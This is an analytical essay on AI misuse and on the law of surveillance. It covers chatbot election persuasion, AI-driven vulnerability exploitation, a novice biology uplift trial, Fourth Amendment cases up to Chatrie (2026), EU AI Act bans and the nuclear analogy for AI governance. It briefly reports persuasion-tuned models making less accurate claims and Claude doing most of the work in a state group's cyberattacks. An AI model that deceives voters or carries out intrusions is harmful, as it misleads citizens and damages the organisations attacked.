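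Private conversations are harder to answer, because a candidate can't reply to a message that only one voter has seen. In *Persuading Voters Using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had people talk with a chatbot that argued for one candidate. In the American experiment, likely Trump voters who talked with a pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, about four times the typical effect of television advertisements tested in earlier elections. Opposition voters moved about ten points in similar experiments before the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025.

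Persuasion and deception are different, but they may go together. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

These experiments measure how well AI can persuade people who have agreed to talk politics with it. A campaign would have to get voters to start the conversation and keep going, which is hard for human canvassers too. So far the continuity view fits the evidence on public fakes well. It is harder to assess for private persuasion, because nobody has a good count of how often that happens.

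### Attacks on software

In 1988 the Morris worm, a program written by a graduate student, spread to about 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. Attackers have automated their work ever since. Kapoor and colleagues noted that security researchers and hackers had long used tools that feed programs random input to find flaws. In early 2024 they knew of no evidence that anyone had used an open AI model for such an attack.

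That conclusion is now out of date. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that more than 100,000 software flaws had been publicly recorded that year by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

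A steady 1.4% sounds like an argument for the continuity view, because it suggests that criminals have not become keener to use what they find. But the total more than doubled:

**2025: 1.4% × fewer than 50,000 = fewer than 700 exploited flaws**

**2026: 1.4% × more than 100,000 = more than 1,400 exploited flaws**

The 2026 figure covers only ten and a half months. The share would have had to fall by more than half to keep the number of exploited flaws from rising.

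Recorded flaws are an imperfect measure of harm, however. Many had existed for years, and recording a flaw is usually a step toward fixing it, so part of the surge is good news. An exploited flaw may also have one victim or ten thousand. The count shows that attackers are using more flaws than before, but not how much more damage they do.

There is some direct evidence of AI doing attackers' work. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations, and that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and the hackers had to check Claude's output because the passwords it reported finding sometimes did not work.

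Kapoor and colleagues rated the added danger as low partly on the stated assumption that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools for finding flaws. This may still be true of large software companies, but hospitals with old equipment and towns with one technician also have to install the fixes. AI has made finding flaws easier for everyone, while installing a fix on a machine that cannot be switched off during the day remains slow. A flood of new flaws can therefore hurt the slowest defenders even while the best ones get safer.

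### Biological weapons

Biological weapons are old, but small groups have rarely managed to use them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its biological attacks in the early 1990s failed, and it killed people with nerve gas instead. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory. People worry that AI could give untrained people some of a scientist's skill.

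*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that imitate part of the work of producing a virus. All could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without some of the usual safety filters. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without it.

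AI did help a little with individual steps. The group with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI lost confidence in it, while people without it became surer that it would have helped them.

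So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, the researchers would have needed roughly 300 people in each group. The trial is therefore much better evidence that AI in 2025 did not turn novices into competent technicians than that AI had no effect.

AI helps far more on tests that people take at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI had an accuracy of over 17%, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. This means their odds of answering correctly were about four times as high. The two studies are consistent if the hard part for a beginner is working with living material by hand, which no chatbot can do for them.

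Hong and colleagues' result supports the continuity view for the models of mid-2025, but current models are considerably stronger. About one novice in fifteen finished without AI, using only the internet. These novices had a fully equipped laboratory and harmless materials, whereas someone planning an attack would have to find a laboratory and dangerous materials without attracting attention.

Average results can miss the most serious risk. If AI helped one more person in a million to succeed, a trial of 153 people could not detect it, yet that person might cause more deaths than all fraud and hacking attacks combined. Estimating a small yearly risk of nuclear war from eighty years without one is hard for the same reason.

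### Comparing the five

Four features help explain why people use a cheap capacity for abuse or leave it alone. They are the number of people who could commit the abuse, whether it needs scarce materials, whether others can see it, and whether the victim can hit back. This table lists them for nuclear attacks and surveillance as well as for the five abuses:

| Abuse | Possible perpetrators | Scarce materials | Visibility | Victim's power to retaliate |
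|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack | Nine governments | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Immediate and total | Great, if the victim or an ally has nuclear weapons |
| Surveillance with AI | Governments, police and companies | None, but needs access to data | Low | Almost none |
| Fake sexual images | Almost anyone | None | High once shared, none if kept | Little beyond removal and prosecution |
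| Fraud | Anyone online, mostly organized gangs | None, but needs ways to move money | The loss shows, often late, and the thief stays hidden | Little, since many thieves are abroad |
| Political deception | Campaigns, governments and individuals | None | High for public fakes, low for private messages | Some, since candidates can reply |
| Software attacks | Criminals and governments, with less skill than before | None | Often hidden for months | Some between governments, little for a company |
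| Biological weapons | Few now, perhaps many more with better AI | Some, but fewer than for a nuclear bomb | An outbreak shows, but its source may not | Little against a hidden group |

Fake images and fraud look most like surveillance. They need no rare material, one person can repeat them thousands of times, and the victims have little to threaten anyone with. They should also be the abuses that most reliably become more common as the cost of each one falls. The evidence supports this for fake images. Fraud has also grown rapidly, but the growth began before AI.

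Deceiving voters in public resembles neither surveillance nor nuclear weapons, because it needs an audience to succeed, and that audience includes people who will expose it. Private persuasion is closer to surveillance, especially if a campaign uses what it knows about a voter to choose what to tell them. Private persuasion and surveillance may even use the same purchased data.

Whether software attacks resemble nuclear weapons depends on who is attacking. Governments can retaliate against each other's hackers, and fear of retaliation probably explains some of their restraint in attacking power grids and water systems, as it does with nuclear weapons. A criminal gang that locks a hospital's files has no such reason to hold back, and for the hospital the attack is much like fraud.

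Biological weapons resemble nuclear weapons in the harm a single attack could do and in how rarely they have been used for mass killing. The reasons for restraint are weaker, though. A government that released a disease would risk retaliation and infecting its own people, but a small group might stay hidden or not care. The difficulty of the work has been the public's main protection from such groups, much as the cost of following a car limits surveillance. Nuclear bombs will stay hard to make as long as governments guard uranium and plutonium. The skill to make a biological weapon is harder to guard, and AI models are getting better at teaching.

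## Whether law and restraint can restore the old limits

Unplanned obstacles used to limit many abuses. Detectives could follow only a few people at a time, and armies needed weeks to do what one warhead can do in a minute. When technology removes such an obstacle, judges, legislators and diplomats can try to replace it with a deliberate one. American courts have been doing this for surveillance for decades. Governments have done it for nuclear weapons with treaties and inspections, but those depend on physical properties of uranium and plutonium that data lacks.

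### Protection that nobody wrote down

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the police usually need a judge's warrant to search. For a long time, following a car did not count as a search, because anyone on the road can see where a car goes. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court applied the same rule to officers who used a beeper to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin.

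The Supreme Court's *United States v. Jones* (2012) tested that rule on GPS. Police had tracked Antoine Jones, a suspected drug dealer in Washington, for 28 days, and the record of his trips to a stash house helped convict him. All nine justices agreed that this was a search, but five of them signed an opinion that relied on the police having attached a GPS device to his car. That reasoning does not cover tracking through phones, which people carry voluntarily.

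Justice Alito's opinion, which three other justices joined, relied on how long the tracking lasted. He wrote that constables in the 1790s had no realistic way to do the same. Because the police could not follow most suspects for a month, he reasoned, people reasonably expected that they would not. He thought the tracking became a search before the end of the four weeks, at least for most crimes, but did not say when. Justice Sonia Sotomayor signed the majority opinion and also agreed with him about long-term tracking, so five justices held that view.

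The law professor Harry Surden had already described the general pattern in *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007). He pointed out that physical obstacles regulate people much as laws do, by making some conduct harder. A landowner builds a fence on purpose, but many obstacles are side effects of the technology of the day. For example, people assume that a stranger across the street cannot see inside a closed bag, and legislatures don't need to forbid looking because nobody can do it.

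Surden used the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's definition of a right, in which one person's right consists of other people's duty not to do something. If an act is so difficult or expensive that other people reliably don't do it, the difficulty or expense protects a person as the duty would. Surden called this protection a structural right. Such rights are fragile because they can disappear without any change in the law, for example when a company starts selling a new scanner. Since no statute has changed, the people who lose the protection may have trouble naming what they lost. Surden therefore advised policymakers to look for these hidden protections before a new technology becomes widespread.

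He also pointed out that practical obstacles are crude. The cost of five cars kept the police from following innocent people for a month, but also from following some kidnappers. A law can separate the two cases by requiring a warrant for long tracking, with an exception for emergencies. In that respect a good law could be better than the old limit. But laws work only if officials obey them or someone catches those who don't, while the cost of a surveillance team held back honest and dishonest officers alike.

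### Tightening and loosening the rules

Courts often respond to new technology in the way Surden hoped policymakers would. Kerr (2011), in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, argued that this habit explains much of American search law, which many scholars consider a mess. To try to restore the earlier balance, the Supreme Court tends to tighten the rules when a new tool gives the police much more power and loosen them when a new tool helps criminals.

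Kerr explained the idea by imagining a "Year Zero" in which neither criminals nor the police have any tools. Each later invention shifts the balance between them. Cars let suspects drive away with the evidence, so the police may search a car without a warrant, though they need one to search a house. Thermal imagers let officers detect heat inside a home from the street, so in 2001 the Court required a warrant to use them this way.

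A new technology can help both criminals and the police. The telephone let criminals plan together without meeting, and it also let the police listen in. The Court eventually protected what callers say but not the numbers they dial, which is close to Schneier's distinction between spying and surveillance. AI can also help both sides, and if gangs use it to run thousands of scams at once, Kerr's theory could support giving investigators more freedom, as well as tighter limits on watching everybody else.

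Kerr advised the Supreme Court to wait until a technology, its uses and its social effects have settled before deciding how the Fourth Amendment applies to it. Judges who rule early are likely to misjudge what the tool will become. The Court could instead write rules that expire, but Kerr thought delay was usually better.

Delay also has drawbacks. The police had been using geofence warrants for ten years before the Supreme Court ruled on them, and by then the appeals court that covers Virginia had split seven to seven on whether they involved a search. AI may never settle in the way Kerr wanted, because its price and abilities change every year.

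Kerr's advice was for judges and Surden's advice to act early was for policymakers, so the two are compatible. Legislatures are also better placed than courts to write rules that expire. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government had used to collect Americans' phone records, was due to lapse on June 1, 2015, so Congress had to act to keep the program going. On June 2, it passed a law that ended bulk collection under that section.

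### When more becomes different

Alito's opinion in *Jones* implied that a month of tracking can be a search even though a day of it is not. The federal appeals court in Washington had made a similar argument in the same case in 2010, and lawyers now call it the mosaic theory. Under this theory, facts that reveal little individually can reveal a great deal together, so collecting enough of them can be a search. The appeals court gave the example of a woman who visits a gynecologist and, a few weeks later, a baby shop. The first visit reveals little by itself, but the two together suggest that she is pregnant.

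Connections grow faster than the time spent watching. If a person makes four stops a day, the number of pairs of stops that an investigator could compare is

**n(n − 1) / 2, where n is the number of stops**

Four stops in one day make 6 pairs. At that rate, four weeks give 112 stops and 6,216 pairs, so watching for 28 times as long yields about 1,000 times as many possible connections. Most of them mean nothing, but software can check them all, which a detective with a notebook would never do.

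Kerr objected in a 2012 article, *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, that courts have no principled way to say when separate acts of surveillance add up to a search. A judge would have to decide how many days are too many, whether a pause restarts the count, and whether to add phone records to GPS data. An officer has to know the answers before starting. Kerr also doubted that people's expectations could settle these questions, because very few people know how common any kind of surveillance is.

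Bankston and Soltani proposed that using a new surveillance technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. They admitted that the factor of ten was somewhat arbitrary, but anyone who knows the prices can apply it. This table uses their estimates of the cost of tracking one person for 28 days. A Stingray is a device that finds a nearby phone by imitating a phone tower.

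| New technique | Compared with | Times cheaper | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beeper | Five cars | 2.6 | No |
| Stingray | Five cars | 2.6 | No |
| GPS device | Beeper | 295 | Yes |
| Phone tracking through T-Mobile | Beeper | 25 | Yes |

The rule explains why the Supreme Court allowed police to track a suspect with a beeper in *Knotts* in 1983, and why five justices objected to long-term GPS tracking in 2012. In *Knotts* the Court refused to treat police efficiency as unconstitutional. Bankston and Soltani replied that they welcomed better policing and objected only to sudden, very large gains in police power with no new legal limits.

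A fixed number does not remove the problem of duration, however. A GPS device costs $240 for anything up to a month, while a beeper costs $200 to install and remove and $105 for each hour of driving. GPS is therefore ten times cheaper once

**(200 + 105 × hours) / 240 ≥ 10**

which happens after about 21 hours. Less tracking than that would not trigger the rule. Bankston and Soltani wanted protection for phone tracking of any length, but their own prices do not quite support it. Two hours of tracking through AT&T would have cost $125, against $410 with a beeper, so it was only about three times cheaper.

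The rule also compares each tool only with the generation before it. If three generations in a row each cut the cost by a factor of five, none would trigger the rule, although tracking would have become 125 times cheaper. AI companies that compare each new model only with the last one have the same problem.

Language models expose another gap because they mainly cut the cost of reviewing information, which these estimates leave out. The roughly thousandfold drop in the cost of listening to speech would easily exceed the tenfold threshold. But the test decides whether collecting information is a search, and an agency may already have the recordings.

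### Chatrie v. United States

The case came from a geofence warrant that police obtained after a credit union in Virginia was robbed in 2019. Witnesses and cameras showed that the robber seemed to be talking on a phone as he approached, but police learned little else. Google first gave them anonymous data on the 19 phones that had been nearby, then two hours of movements for nine of those phones, and finally three names. One was Okello Chatrie, who had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and left toward a residential area.

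On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the police had carried out a search. Only five justices joined the reasoning, which Justice Elena Kagan wrote. She had signed Alito's opinion in *Jones*, but this time Alito dissented.

Kagan started from *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Court had protected a week of records from phone towers. Google's Location History was more precise. It logged a phone about 720 times a day, compared with 101 for the tower records, and it could place the phone within 20 meters and estimate which floor it was on. The tower records showed only that a phone was somewhere in an area of an eighth of a square mile to four square miles, which is roughly 260 to 8,200 times the area of a circle with a 20-meter radius.

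The majority cared even more that the police could look into the past with almost no effort. To use a GPS device, officers have to choose a suspect first. With Location History, they could wait until after the event to choose any place and time, and records would already exist for everyone there whose phone used the service. A police department could afford to follow 19 people for an hour with five-car teams, which would cost about $5,200 at Bankston and Soltani's prices, but the officers would have had to know about the robbery in advance.

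The government asked for an exemption, because the police had taken only two hours of data. Kagan gave several reasons for refusing:

- Two hours can include a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally.
- The Fourth Amendment has never depended on how much the police find. In the case that first protected phone calls, they had recorded only 18 minutes.
- Officers who can pick the most useful two hours from a huge store of records gain an advantage from the choice, so the short period does little to limit their power.
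- A limit would be hard to apply. If it were six hours, an officer might ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.

The government also conceded that tracking someone into a private home would "probably" be a search, but said that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan answered that the police cannot know where a person went until they look, so the rule has to be the same whatever they find.

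This avoids Kerr's objection to the mosaic theory, at least for phone locations, because judges no longer have to count days or hours. They still have to decide which other kinds of data get the same protection. Under the third-party doctrine, which dates from the 1970s, people have no Fourth Amendment claim to information they voluntarily give to a business, such as a bank. Alito pointed out that card payments can also reveal a person's doctor, church and politics. He asked whether police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments, and the majority did not answer.

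Alito also thought Chatrie had chosen to share his movements, since only about a third of Google's account holders had turned on Location History. Kagan replied that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn it on without explaining how often it would record their location. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but agreed with Alito that Chatrie had given up any claim to data about his public movements. Clarence Thomas, the third dissenter, joined only the part of the opinion in which Alito argued that the Court should not have taken the case.

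Justice Neil Gorsuch, who supplied the sixth vote, wanted to treat the location records as Chatrie's property, much like a diary kept in someone else's safe. He asked why an hour of digital tracking should violate a person's privacy when an officer may follow the same person for an hour. The best reply is Kagan's point about the store of records. An officer who spends an hour following one person cannot follow anyone else during that time, whereas searching the database takes almost no time or effort.

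The Court left open whether Chatrie's warrant was valid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have ruled it invalid because, after the first step, it let officers choose whose movements and names to get without going back to a judge. The officers first asked for the extra data on all 19 phones and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Even if Chatrie wins on the warrant, he may gain nothing, since courts usually admit evidence that officers collected in good faith, and Alito put his chances at virtually zero.

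The ruling also came too late to affect most new cases involving Google, because the company had stopped keeping Location History on its servers in July 2025. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber had also received such warrants, but Google was the only company known to have responded. Alito complained that the Court was ruling on an obsolete technique. The Court's reasoning will still matter if another company builds a similar store of location data.

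### Buying data instead of demanding it

*Carpenter* extended Fourth Amendment protection to phone-tower records in 2018, so Dwarkesh Patel was too sweeping when he wrote in March 2026 that Americans have no such protection for data they share with a bank, phone company or e-mail provider. In June 2026 Justice Kagan listed e-mails, documents and photographs among the things that people reasonably expect the government not to see, even when Google stores them.

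The gap is wider for data that the government buys. In *Chatrie* the police had demanded the records. An agency that pays a data broker forces no one to hand over data, so its lawyers can argue that it has not searched anyone. The Defense Intelligence Agency took this position in 2021, when it told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for purchased location data. Opponents can draw a good reply from Kagan's reasoning, since a month of someone's movements is just as revealing when the government has paid for it. The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

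In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199. The act would have stopped government agencies from buying records that they would otherwise need a court's permission to get, but the Senate did not vote on it. In the same month Congress barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control, but brokers could still sell it to American agencies. In 2025 Montana became the first state to stop its own officials from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get.

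A ban on purchases would not affect the records that agencies already hold, such as tax returns, visa files and license-plate scans. The Fourth Amendment mostly governs how officials get information, not how they analyze it afterward. If an agency has lawfully acquired a million files, asking a language model to read them all probably does not count as a new search. AI lets agencies do this analysis with far less labor, and American law regulates it less than it regulates collection.

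It is possible to set rules for searching stored data. The NSA's phone-records program, for example, required analysts to get approval before looking up a number. But the agency was responsible for its own compliance, and outsiders could not check it because they did not know the program existed.

### What the European Union bans

The European Union chose to forbid particular uses of AI. The first bans in its AI Act took effect in February 2025, and several of them concern surveillance:

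- Nobody may build a face-recognition database by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or from security cameras.
- The police may not predict that a person will commit a crime from a personality profile alone.
- Nobody may use a person's face or other physical traits to infer race, religion, politics or sexual orientation.
- Employers and schools may not use AI to read people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.
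- The police may not scan faces in public places in real time, with exceptions for finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, stopping an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in serious crimes.

A company that breaks these rules can face a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide sales, whichever is higher. The police generally need approval from a judge or an independent authority before using live face scanning under an exception to the ban.

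The Act does not apply to AI that governments use only for military, defense or national security purposes, so an intelligence agency can do things that a police force cannot. The bans concentrate on faces, bodies and profiles, and none explicitly prohibits using a language model to summarize millions of intercepted messages, the use that most worried Schneier.

The Act is also stricter about watching people live than about looking them up later. Police may search recorded footage for a suspect's face if they meet certain conditions. The American majority in *Chatrie* worried most about searches of past records, because records of everyone's past let officers choose their targets after the fact. Live scanning can deter people from going to a protest, and police can use stored footage to identify them a year later, so a country that wants to protect protesters needs rules for both.

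### Why inspectors can count uranium

Nuclear treaties rely on measuring things. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors treat plutonium and enriched uranium much as an auditor treats cash:

**missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock**

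Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 150. It should have 1,050. If inspectors find only 1,040, then 10 kilograms are missing, and the International Atomic Energy Agency considers 8 kilograms roughly enough for a bomb. But if a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and the measurements are off by 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals.

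Inspectors can detect missing plutonium by subtraction because plutonium that leaves a building is no longer in it. If an official copies a database of everyone's movements, the original still has the same number of records, so the subtraction gives zero. Likewise, once a company has published an AI model that can describe a camera frame, a government can download it, and there is no shipment for an inspector to count.

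Nuclear inspections have failed too, mostly when governments stopped cooperating. Iraq hid a weapons program from inspectors until after the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, in June 2025. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, inspectors could no longer verify where the uranium was, though they still knew how much to look for.

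Computer chips are one part of AI surveillance that is physical enough to control, at least in principle, and governments already restrict their export. But a data center can process security footage in the morning and customer complaints in the afternoon, so counting its chips does not show what they are used for. Plutonium has far fewer uses, and an inspector who finds an undeclared store of it has found a violation.

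Large stores of personal data are the closer match to bomb material, because mass surveillance is impossible without them. Google's 2025 decision to stop keeping the location records of hundreds of millions of people in one central place worked a little like dismantling a stockpile, because it left the police no such store to demand. Deleting records, or never collecting them, protects people even from an official who would ignore a warrant rule. But deletion has to happen before anyone copies the records, and Google could reverse its decision.

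### Whether AI should be governed like the bomb

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon started an argument about whether nuclear weapons are a useful comparison for AI. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, took the comparison literally in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. In January 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had said that selling advanced chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson answered that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have had every reason to destroy the company. If AI will be that powerful, he argued, Anthropic must either accept that Congress and the president decide how the government uses it, or expect the government to break the company or remove Amodei.

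Thompson thought that laws matter only when someone can enforce them, and his main example was international law. But he shared the worry about surveillance. He wrote that many of the safeguards people thought they had were "mostly due to the friction entailed in overcoming them", which is also Surden's argument. He wanted new laws and stronger oversight by elected officials, and he did not want a company's chief executive to have a veto.

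Patel replied that AI is much more like industrialization than like a bomb, because it has thousands of uses in every part of the economy and a nuclear weapon has only one. The Industrial Revolution also produced terrible weapons, including nuclear ones, and free societies restricted those weapons without giving the government control of every factory. Patel wanted governments to do the same for AI by banning specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and passing laws against state surveillance.

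He also argued that Thompson's analogy assumes a single supplier. The Pentagon could buy from several other AI companies, so it did not need to punish the one that refused. Patel conceded that if one company ever had an insurmountable lead and could take over the world with it, that company should not be private. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many companies will be able to build the most powerful systems.

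The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) thought Thompson might well be right about how powerful governments behave, but argued that predicting an action does not justify it. He also doubted that fear of a private superweapon explained what the Pentagon had done. In his view, a government with that fear would have dealt with the whole industry and asked Congress for new powers, whereas this one had singled out one supplier and accepted similar terms from OpenAI for ending a contract.

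Patel did not think refusals like Anthropic's would work for long. He expected many companies to match the leading models of early 2026 within about a year, and at least one of them to help a government watch its citizens. He thought only laws and a shared norm could then prevent this surveillance, and he modeled the norm on the one against using nuclear weapons in war, which the world built up after 1945.

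He was also wary of giving the government broad powers over AI, because officials could stretch terms such as "threats to national security" to punish a company whose model refused to spy. That is a reason to prefer narrow laws that bind the agencies, such as a ban on buying location data without a warrant. Thompson's demand for accountable oversight is compatible with such laws. His argument about enforcement applies to them too, because a president who controls the agencies can ignore a rule unless courts, Congress or the public find out and can act.

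A violation of the nuclear norm would be easier to recognize than a violation of a surveillance norm. If a government used a nuclear weapon, the whole world would know within hours, and nobody could call it something else. Patel himself predicted that no government will ever call its own program mass surveillance, and the NSA's phone-records program ran for more than a decade before Snowden's leak revealed it. A norm against AI surveillance would therefore need laws that force agencies to disclose what data they buy and how they search it, so that outsiders could tell when an agency had broken the norm.
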